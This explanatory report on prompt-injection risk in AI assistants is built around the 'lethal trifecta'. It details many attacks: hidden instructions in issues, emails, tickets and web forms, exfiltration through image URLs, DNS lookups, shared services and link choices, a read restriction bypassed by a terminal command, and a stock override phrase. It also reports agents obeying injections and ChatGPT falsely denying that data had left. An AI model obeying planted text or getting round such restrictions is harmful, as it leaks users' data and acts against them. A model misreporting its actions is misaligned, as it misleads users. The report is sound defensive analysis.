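# The Lethal Trifecta and Other Criteria for When an Assistant Feature Changes Risk

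## How a feature can change risk when the model stays the same

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a product built around a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text. Developers release new models every few months and add features in between, such as reading web pages, searching a mailbox or remembering earlier conversations. An assistant feature is any capability that a developer adds to the product, with or without a new model. A feature can make an assistant considerably more dangerous even when the model stays the same, because the damage that a model's output can do depends on what the product connects it to.

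### The parts of an assistant

A model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To influence its answer, information must be in the context window, the text that the model can process at once. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any document that the product has fetched.

The model needs tools to do more than answer. A tool is a function in ordinary software. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window as more text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into those that retrieve (searching, reading a file) and those that execute (writing a file, sending an email, running a command). A connector links the assistant to an outside service, such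 as email or file storage, and often provides both kinds of tool. People usually call an assistant an agent once it uses tools over several steps to finish a task.

The host is the application that connects all these parts. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data from different suppliers, each supplier runs a server, and the host opens a separate client for each server. A server receives only the context it needs and has no access to the whole conversation or to the other servers. The host keeps the full history, combines the servers' responses and enforces permissions. The supplier of a mail connector therefore cannot see whether the same user has also switched on web browsing, because the two are combined only in the host.

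### One assistant, three additions

An assistant with no tools may give its user bad advice, but a stranger can't influence it, because only the user and the developer write what the model reads. Its only output is a reply on the screen.

The developer then lets the model read web pages. The model now takes in untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks for help finding an apartment, and an instruction hidden in one of the listings makes the assistant recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. The user loses some time and perhaps some money, but can still visit the apartment before renting it.

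The next feature is inbox access, which changes two things. The assistant gains private data, such as bank statements and password-reset messages. It also gains a second source of untrusted content, because an attacker can email the model and tell it what to do, as Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A hostile email can now make the assistant leave a message out of the summary the user asked for, or invent one. It may also make the assistant leak data, since the assistant can still fetch web pages and a web address can carry a few stolen words.

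Once the assistant can send mail, the stranger can attack more directly. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has used one example of this for years. In the 2023 version (collected in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*), a user asks an assistant called Marvin to summarise five recent emails, and one of them contains instructions to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and then delete it. Marvin has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

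OpenAI found a working attack on its own product, ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a second language model that OpenAI trained, by trial and error, to attack the agent. In the demonstration, the attacking model plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the CEO. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf. It never writes the out-of-office reply. The attack leaked no secrets, but it would still have harmed the user.

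Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions, none of which measures how capable the model is. The three additions change three of them: how trustworthy the agent's outside sources are, how sensitive the data it can access is, and whether it can act or only look things up. The other four are workflow, memory, choice of tools and user interface.

A blunter way to judge the risk of each step is to suppose that the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. David C recommends this to designers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker with direct access to a web reader can do very little harm to its user, but one with direct access to a mailbox can do whatever its owner can.

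### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attack works because the model processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The developer's rules, the user's request and a hostile email all end up in that sequence, and nothing in it reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

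The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that a language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that a stranger can persuade to use its privileges on his behalf.

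Developers label each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the labels different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether models' internal states reflect these labels. They trained classifiers on those states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The classifiers then identified text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

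It is less clear how often injections succeed against a good current model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret from it. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed. That would put the success rate below roughly one in 2,000 if those emails were a fair sample of what a serious attacker would send, but they may not have been. In an October 2025 paper that Willison reviewed, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, letting the attacker adjust and retry. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

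Ye and colleagues draw a distinction that may reconcile these results. If a model resists an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, rewording the injection should make no difference. If it resists because the text resembles attacks from its training, a reworded injection may succeed. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work in the second way. Irarrázaval's result fits either explanation, and his assistant's prompt also had explicit rules against following instructions in emails.

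If the true rate is one in 2,000, an attacker who reaches 100,000 users with one hidden instruction each can expect about 50 successes. With the same model and the same rate, the result is 50 poor apartment recommendations if the assistant only reads the web, but 50 compromised mailboxes if it reads and sends mail.

Few people in the field expect the success rate of prompt injection to reach zero. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams aimed at people. In Infosecurity Magazine's conference report *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel also traces the problem to the single token sequence. Fogel adds that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of actions.

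In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant use of the technique by real attackers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the security company Barracuda was finding phishing emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Adrien Merveille of Check Point, another security company, describes a different kind of attack in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. A firm had set AI agents to read its security logs. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their own web requests, telling the agent to stop logging their address for ten minutes, and it did. This is one vendor's account of an unnamed client, but it shows that untrusted content can reach an AI through security logs as well as web pages and email.

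### Jailbreaks and mistakes

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the model to ignore its safety training, for example to get a recipe for napalm. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim, and the attacker may never have used the product. In 2024, Willison limited the term "prompt injection" to attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text in one prompt.

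Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP, a foundation that publishes a widely used ranking of security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Many security people instead distinguish direct injection, where the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, where it arrives inside a document. Jailbreaking and injection also overlap in practice. Some products keep their safety rules as plain text in the prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat filters that developers built to catch injections.

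Willison's separation of jailbreaks from prompt injections is still the more useful one for judging features. A jailbreak attacks safeguards inside the model, so testing the model alone reveals a good deal about it. The harm an injection can do depends on the application. In one of his examples, an injection against a translation app might produce a translation in pirate slang, which harms nobody. He also warns against buying a filter trained on jailbreaks to stop injections. Such a filter may block a request for napalm instructions but allow a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them, because the second request is wrong only because of who wrote it. The separation is not perfectly clean, since tools also increase the harm a jailbreak can do, as Kim and colleagues note.

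Some failures involve no attacker, as when the assistant picks the wrong Anna from the address book or deletes a thread instead of archiving it. Kim and colleagues point out that hallucination, a model's tendency to state invented things as fact, does more damage once an agent can act on what it has made up. The power to send mail raises the risk of both mistakes and attacks, but estimating the two risks takes different evidence. A developer can estimate the rate of mistakes by watching ordinary use. An attacker looks for the unusual case and then repeats it, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. An assistant that gets 99 tasks in 100 right might suit plenty of people, but if it resists only 99 hostile emails in 100, an attacker who keeps writing will eventually succeed.

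A feature can also raise the risk of accidental damage while barely changing the risk of an attack. An assistant that is allowed to delete files but reads only what its user has written can do a lot of damage by mistake, though a stranger has almost no way to manipulate it.

### What developers write down

Safety documentation comes in several kinds. A system card is a developer's published report on the safety testing and limits of a model or product. A risk report is broader and sets out the developer's case for how likely its models are to cause serious harm and why its safeguards suffice. Help pages tell users what a feature does and how to use it carefully. For example, OpenAI's undated help page *Understanding prompt injections* (distinct from the company's November 2025 post of the same title) explains the attack to ordinary users and suggests ways to stay safer. Administrators' guides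 are for the staff who run an assistant inside an organisation and decide, for instance, which connectors employees may switch on. Some explanations appear in the product itself. When a user connects ChatGPT to another app, OpenAI explains which data the assistant may access, how it may use that data and what could go wrong.

System cards and risk reports mostly cover models, while help pages and guides tend to cover features. The reasons are probably practical. Test results apply to the model that was tested, and a model's release gives the report a name and a date. A feature, by contrast, may reach users gradually, and its risk depends on what else each user has connected.

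The practice is not uniform. In July 2025 OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT agent, a feature that operates a browser. When OpenAI released Atlas that October, the launch post mostly referred readers to the July card for questions about prompt injection. This disappointed Willison, whose biggest question about Atlas concerned prompt injection. Shortly afterwards, he found the fullest account of the protections in a long Twitter post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer.

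The email assistant gained the ability to read web pages, then access to the inbox, then the ability to send email, all on the same model. A developer that wrote system cards only for new models would have published its card before the first of these additions and would not have had to publish another after the last. Which features change risk, and how could a developer recognise them before launch? Which of them should also create a duty to document the change, beyond what the law already requires? That duty could fall on the model's developer, the maker of the host, the supplier of a connector or the user who switched on all the features.

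## The lethal trifecta: definition, argument and hard cases

On 16 June 2025 Simon Willison defined the lethal trifecta as three characteristics that become dangerous when one system combines them. The system has access to the user's private data, it takes in untrusted content by any route through which an attacker's text or images could reach the model, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry stolen data. Security people call this kind of theft exfiltration. Willison had used the phrase "lethal trifecta" three weeks earlier, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), for an attack on users of GitHub, the code-hosting site.

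Willison's definition doesn't refer to the model, so a developer could apply it to a list of planned features before launch, without running any tests. That is much of its appeal as a criterion. But it covers only data theft, so it leaves out harms like the one in OpenAI's demonstration, where ChatGPT Atlas resigned on its user's behalf.

### The argument in steps

Willison argues informally, but his reasoning breaks down into five steps:

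1. Models follow instructions in the content they read, whoever wrote it.
2. No filter catches every malicious instruction.
3. An attacker who fails can try again.
4. So an attacker can eventually make a system with all three legs leak.
5. Only removing a leg prevents this reliably.

In 2025, Willison wrote that if a web page told a model to email out private data, there was a very good chance that the model would do it. That claim is too strong, at least for today's models, though his argument only requires that models sometimes obey. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Nearly all the injections that Khodayari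 and colleagues had collected were blunt orders to drop the current task, so a subtler attacker might do better.

The claim about filters has held up better. The main evidence for it is the test of 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), described earlier.

The best evidence on the other side is a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that the company reported in August 2026. The agent ran in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces most of the user's approvals. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models, and an Anthropic employee said that they should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison says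 he would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He thinks auto mode would miss an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals the data.

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts shared 72 scenarios, and if an attack's chances depend mostly on its scenario, the test rules out only rates above about 4%. Willison originally wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick a system with all three elements of the trifecta. That no longer looks obviously right for the best models, though an attacker may still be able to trick them eventually.

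An attacker can also retry easily, because they rarely have to do it on the victim. Anyone can open an account on the same product, test attacks there until one works, and then send the victim only that one. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security firm Salt Labs got past the defences of the agent Manus in this way. Manus flagged an early attempt, but a later one worked. A patch has since closed the gap, and a vendor who notices an attack can stop it for every user with a patch like this.

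### Is 95% a failing grade?

Vendors often claim that their filters catch figures like "95% of attacks", which Willison calls a failing grade in web application security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 95% at 59. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs 69 and 299 attempts instead, which are still small numbers for someone sending automated email.

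Real attempts aren't independent, which mostly helps the attacker. If a filter misses one wording, it will probably miss it again, for every customer, so an attacker who finds that wording can keep using it. The advertised 95% also applies only to the attacks in a test set, and a real attacker can use others.

Still, the grade depends on what the filter is for. If someone plants a hidden line on a web page and never revises it, a filter that catches 95% of such lines is well worth having, because it cuts the number of victims by a factor of 20. The same filter is worth very little if it is all that protects one executive's mailbox from a patient attacker.

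In September 2025, The Economist argued more generally that AI engineers should overbuild to allow for unreliable parts, as Victorian engineers did because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agrees about building software on language models, but not about securing it against an adversary. His objection seems right for targeted attacks. Redundancy protects against independent failures, but an attacker who can test messages beforehand will keep trying until one gets past every layer at once.

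### Removing a leg

The logic of the argument's last step is hard to fault. If the assistant has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads no untrusted content, the attacker can't give it instructions, and if it has no outbound channel, the data can't leave. Removing one of these three conditions is more reliable than filtering because ordinary software can enforce the removal without relying on a model to judge a text.

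Vendors mostly behave as if they agree with Willison. He lists 14 products in which researchers had reported this kind of flaw, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. He adds that developers of a single application can reduce the risk with some newer design techniques, but that these aren't available to users who combine tools from different suppliers. He thinks the only safe course for those users is to avoid combining all three capabilities.

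### The GitHub case

One of the attacks that prompted the definition needed only one MCP server, the one GitHub offers. Programmers store code on GitHub in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository and read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The server lets an assistant do all of this for a user. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, it works with the user's own account, so it can also read the user's private repositories.

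Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company's researchers carried out on demonstration repositories. The attacker files an issue on the victim's public repository, with malicious instructions written in ordinary text. Later the owner asks the assistant, Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The GitHub MCP server returns them, which brings the attacker's text into the context window. The assistant follows the instructions and uses the same server to read the private repositories, whose contents also enter the context window. It then writes what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where the attacker can read it. In the demonstration, the pull request exposed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

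Every component worked as its makers intended. Invariant Labs says the flaw isn't in the server's code and that GitHub can't fix it by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

Willison had expected trouble from people who installed several MCP servers, one with private data, another with hostile text and perhaps a third with a way to send data out. Here a single server supplied all three legs. Researchers soon showed the same problem in servers from Supabase, a database service, and Atlassian, which makes workplace software. A reviewer who files each connector under one leg, such as code hosting under private data, would miss this. The reviewer has to check each function separately, such as reading issues, reading private repositories and opening pull requests.

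Invariant's proposed fix complicates the claim that a developer can break the trifecta only by removing a leg. The company suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, meaning one run with one context window. The product keeps all its functions, but text from the public repository and data from the private ones never share a context window. On this view, the trifecta is a property of a session more than of a product, and a developer can break it by separating the legs as well as by removing one. However, the assistant can't work across repositories, which many programmers want it to do. Invariant also sells the software that would enforce the rule, so it has an interest in recommending it.

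### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from researchers who, like Invariant, attack systems to report the flaws. New demonstrations keep appearing. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in ten days of July 2026. Demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, which is all the argument claims, but they give little evidence of how often anyone tries it.

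Two teams have searched the public web for injections that people actually planted. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, notes on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages carried commands to delete the reader's files. There were also few attempts to steal data, and Google considered them unsophisticated. The example it gave was a site owner's experiment.

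Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published the percentage without the counts, so the rise could amount to a few dozen pages or many thousands. The increase suggests growing interest, but it doesn't show whether any of the attempts succeeded. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

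Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were instructions to produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers, and about a quarter were meant to protect the site's content from reuse. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and in nine of those the target was just the developer's standing instructions.

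Both searches started from known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie* notes that an attack can avoid such phrases and present itself as a necessary step in the user's task. Neither team looked at email, tickets or calendars, where an attacker can choose the victim and private data is close at hand. The low counts are therefore good evidence that crude data theft through public web pages is rare, but only weak evidence about more targeted attacks.

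Security companies have reported more purposeful attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers what Forcepoint found on live sites in April 2026, including a request for an API key (a password that one program uses with another) and complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites steering agents into cryptocurrency payments. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever Security said it caught a hostile instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install malware and steal login tokens, and the firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage.

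The largest real campaign among these reports used add-ons. In February 2026 the security researcher Levi found nine malicious "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task, on the main open marketplace for them. Together they had been downloaded about 6,880 times, though not every download necessarily harmed someone. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* also reports that some of the most downloaded skills there were malware.

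Criminals also sell generators for hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages in closed forums, from about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. But in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026), Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron says the vast majority of reporting still comes from research and speculation. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise* (2026) reported a handful of documented victims as of May. All these companies sell protection, so their admissions that attacks are still rare are more believable than their warnings.

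Researchers mostly demonstrate data leaks, while several of the attempts found in the wild try to trigger payments or install malware. Neither of these attacks needs the whole trifecta. An agent that reads web pages and can make payments could lose its user $5,000 without leaking any private data. The sample of real attempts is small and comes from vendors, but it suggests that a developer who checked only for the trifecta would miss some of what attackers currently try to do.

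### Where private data begins

A mailbox is an obvious source of private data. Menlo's 2026 survey, which TechRadar cites, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers and 20% to financial accounts. Other features supply private data less visibly.

Chat memory is one of them. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile web page could make Claude's ordinary chat reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the web addresses it visited. Willison explains that these details came from Claude's memory of past conversations. Memory and web access were enough to complete the trifecta, without a mailbox or file store. Anthropic said that it had already found the vulnerability itself, and has since fixed it. Memory also accumulates with use, so an assistant that stores nothing sensitive in January may store a user's diagnosis by June, even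 if no feature has been added.

An agent that works inside a user's logged-in browser clearly has access to private data. The browser stores session cookies, small pieces of data that keep the user logged in, and Google explains in a separate April 2026 post that thieves who copy them can enter accounts without a password. The agent doesn't need to copy them because the sites already treat it as the user. It can therefore reach private data in every account where the user is logged in, even accounts that its own settings don't list as connected. The same agent in a fresh browser with no logins would have access to almost no private data.

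Internal code is harder to classify. Some companies wouldn't much mind if a stranger read their source code, and open-source projects publish theirs, but a programmer's working folder often contains passwords too. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file but read the whole file, which also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. No attacker was involved, but an attacker with a way to get data out would have targeted the same file.

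A rule against opening such files may not remove access to private data either. Google's coding tool Antigravity refuses by default to open files on a project's exclusion list, which usually covers the files where programmers keep their passwords. In a November 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor that Willison describes, this restriction blocked the model from opening the file, so it read the file with a terminal command instead. Private data therefore has to mean whatever the assistant can reach with any of its tools, and a developer who relies on the settings page will underestimate it.

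### Who could have written this?

Where a text is stored is a poor guide to who wrote it, and so to whether it is trusted. Support tickets are the clearest example. Customers write them, but they sit in a company's own system, where an employee's assistant may read them with high privileges. In the Supabase demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest tickets, and one ticket makes the agent copy a table of secret tokens into the ticket's message thread, where the customer can read it. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, another security company, a stranger's email to a help desk automatically became a ticket in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, where a developer's agent read it. Zenity reported this to Cursor, the agent's maker, which advised people to use only MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison thinks exposure to untrusted content is difficult to eliminate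 because there are so many ways for an attacker's text to get in.

Calendar invitations need even less cooperation from the victim. Proofpoint shows that an invitation can appear in a person's calendar before they accept it. If an assistant then summarises the week, it reads whatever the sender wrote in the agenda.

In a shared workspace, a strict reading of the definition makes a colleague's notes untrusted content, even though the colleague is not an attacker. Playtech gives two reasons for this reading. People copy outside documents into internal knowledge bases, and an intruder with a stolen account can edit a page that an agent will later read. Users also bring in outside text on purpose. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with white text on a white background could make the agent in Notion, a note-taking and documents service, leak a client list when a user asked for a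 summary.

The strict reading treats very little text as trusted beyond what the user typed and what the developer wrote, so almost any connector that is useful at work supplies both untrusted content and private data. A looser reading, which trusts anything behind the company's login, would better show developers how their features differ, but it would not have flagged the tickets. The strict reading is the better choice for a security test because wrongly trusting content can expose private data.

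Tool descriptions are easy to overlook as a source of untrusted text because they look like part of the system. An MCP server supplies a short description of what each tool does and when to use it, and the model reads this along with everything else. Whoever maintains the server can put an instruction there. Invariant Labs distinguishes this attack, "tool poisoning", from the GitHub case, where all the tools were legitimate and the hostile text came from an issue. The distinction doesn't matter for the trifecta, because an outsider's text reaches the model in both cases. The malicious skills that Levi found are similar, as is the file in the downloads folder, which had the same name as a file that coding agents read for standing instructions.

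Mail from a known sender can still carry an attacker's instructions, even though it is the most tempting exception to make. If a developer lets an assistant follow instructions only in messages from the user's contacts, the sender check can fail. ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions* describes how spammers relayed forged mail through Proofpoint's servers, which added real companies' authentication to it. Even when the check works, the account may be stolen, or the message may quote a stranger further down.

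An honest author can also pass on a stranger's influence without knowing it. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Many of these sites publish files that explain their contents to AI agents, and 120 of the files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. Although the companies had written the files themselves, a stranger could register those names and decide what the agents would download. The researchers registered a handful of them and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first machine contacted it within an hour.

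## What counts as an outbound channel

An assistant without private data or untrusted content is usually not much use, so vendors tend to avoid the trifecta by restricting the third element, external communication. Willison considers it by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a product much less useful. But the term suggests email and file uploads, which makes it easy to define too narrowly. Several products have leaked data through actions few people would call communication, such as displaying a picture.

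More exactly, an outbound channel exists when what an outsider can observe can depend on private data. Suppose an assistant handles the same request twice and reads the same hostile web page both times, but the user is called Anna in one run and Boris in the other. If an outsider could tell the two runs apart, there is a channel, even if the assistant didn't write or send anything in the ordinary sense.

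On this definition, opening a web page is a channel, although most people think of it as reading. Whoever runs the server can see the requested address in its logs, including any data placed in it. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, makes this point about Claude's web tool, which leaked personal details even though it could only request pages. An agent limited to read requests can't change a remote site, but it can still leak data.

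An outsider is anyone who isn't entitled to the data, such as the owner of a website or a stranger with an account on the same AI service.

### Images and links in a reply

Most chat products can display images in a reply. The reply contains only the image's address, and the user's browser fetches the image as soon as the reply appears. If an injection makes the model write an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data, the attacker receives the data without the user clicking anything. A link can carry data the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Researchers have used these methods against Slack AI and against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in an attack called EchoLeak.

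Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a flaw of this kind in its agent platform, Agentforce. The security company Noma reported it in July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) explains that many Salesforce customers put a form on their website where anyone can register as a possible buyer, or "lead". Noma hid instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent also looked up the details of other leads and added an image to its reply, with those details in the image's web address.

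Salesforce defended against this with a content security policy, which is a list that a website sends to the browser, naming the domains from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. But the list still included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire, and which anyone could buy for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma's researchers registered it and received the data. Noma said the theft would have been impossible without this gap. Salesforce has since recovered the domain, and from 8 September 2025 it has also prevented its agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list.

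An image can also leak data long after the assistant has finished. Willison describes a May 2026 report on Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening a message could send data to an attacker even though the user was the only recipient. A reviewer who checked only who receives the agent's emails would have missed this.

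### Tools that accept an address

Notion 3.0, released in September 2025, had an agent whose web search tool accepted full URLs as well as search terms. In Abi Raghuram's attack, described earlier, the agent put the clients' names and revenue into a URL on the attacker's site and submitted it to the tool as a query.

As a short-term fix, Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting web addresses. The agent could still put private data into a search query, but the query would go to the search company, whose logs an attacker normally can't read. The fix would work by changing who can see the request. It wouldn't cover Notion's connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub, any of which might provide another channel. Notion lets users decide whether to enable these connectors, and Willison thinks users are unlikely to understand the danger.

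### Approved domains that outsiders can use

Many developers let an agent contact only approved domains. This works if no attacker can receive data at any of them, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, launched in January 2026 with a list of this kind that included Anthropic's own domain. The security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The files stayed on Anthropic's systems until the attacker downloaded them.

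Anthropic had received a warning about this route. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* how data could leave Claude through the same file service. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* named the service again in March 2026, in an attack on an ordinary Claude chat with no connectors. When VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* appeared, Anthropic had fixed the injection that began Oasis's attack but not yet the other problems. A list of domains is probably the wrong tool here, because the user's and attacker's accounts are on the same domain. The software would have to check which account receives the upload.

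The November 2025 attack on Antigravity, described earlier, exploited a simpler version of the problem. The tool's browser could visit only approved domains, but the default list included webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Programmers use it for testing, which may be why it was on the list. Google's bug-reporting page already listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

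ForcedLeak also belongs partly in this group. Salesforce controlled the domain when it approved it, and the approval became dangerous only when the domain's registration lapsed.

### Infrastructure that sessions share

Data can reach an outsider through a shared internal service as well as through a website. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that it creates for a task. Different users' containers can't contact each other, but they can all get extra software from the same internal OpenAI service. Check Point Research found that a container could attach notes to items in that service and that any other container could read them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how this allowed data to pass from one user's container to a stranger's.

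In Check Point's demonstration, reported in September 2026, a malicious prompt or shared conversation told the victim's assistant to look in an internal service for instructions. The assistant then read data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's ChatGPT session could collect it. Meanwhile, it answered the victim's question normally, and the only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail", according to the Finnish site ETN. The attacker needed neither a stolen password nor their own server, as eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* points out. OpenAI has since taken the service out of use.

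A developer who watched only traffic to the public internet would not have noticed this leak, because the data passed between two customers inside OpenAI's own systems.

Check Point Research had found another hidden route earlier in the year, described in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). OpenAI had blocked the containers from the internet, but they could still look up domain names. A lookup converts a name into a numerical address, and the request can pass through several servers to one run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the requested name, which can encode private data. The researchers built a customised ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. A user uploaded lab results, and the patient's name and the assistant's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

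OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. ChatGPT's denial was wrong but not surprising. Check Point says the model assumed its code environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer.

### Why fixed links still leak

Forbidding the assistant to write addresses is only a partial defence. If it can visit only addresses that someone else has written, it can't add a stolen name to one of them, but its choice of which address to visit can still carry information.

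If an assistant picks one of n links and an outsider sees which one, the outsider can learn up to log₂(n) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 26 links, one for each letter, each choice carries up to about 4.7 bits. Eight choices carry up to 37.6 bits, enough to spell any eight-letter name. Even a single link can carry one bit if the assistant can choose whether to open it, and 20 such choices are enough to pick out one record from a million.

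These numbers are upper limits, and the assistant reaches them only if it follows the attacker's scheme accurately. If an assistant can write its own addresses, and an address has room for 2,000 characters of data with 64 possible values each, one request can carry 12,000 bits, about as much as 2,550 choices among 26 links. Restricting the assistant to fixed links therefore makes it very slow to steal a long document, but not a name, a diagnosis or a password. A 128-bit secret key would take 28 choices.

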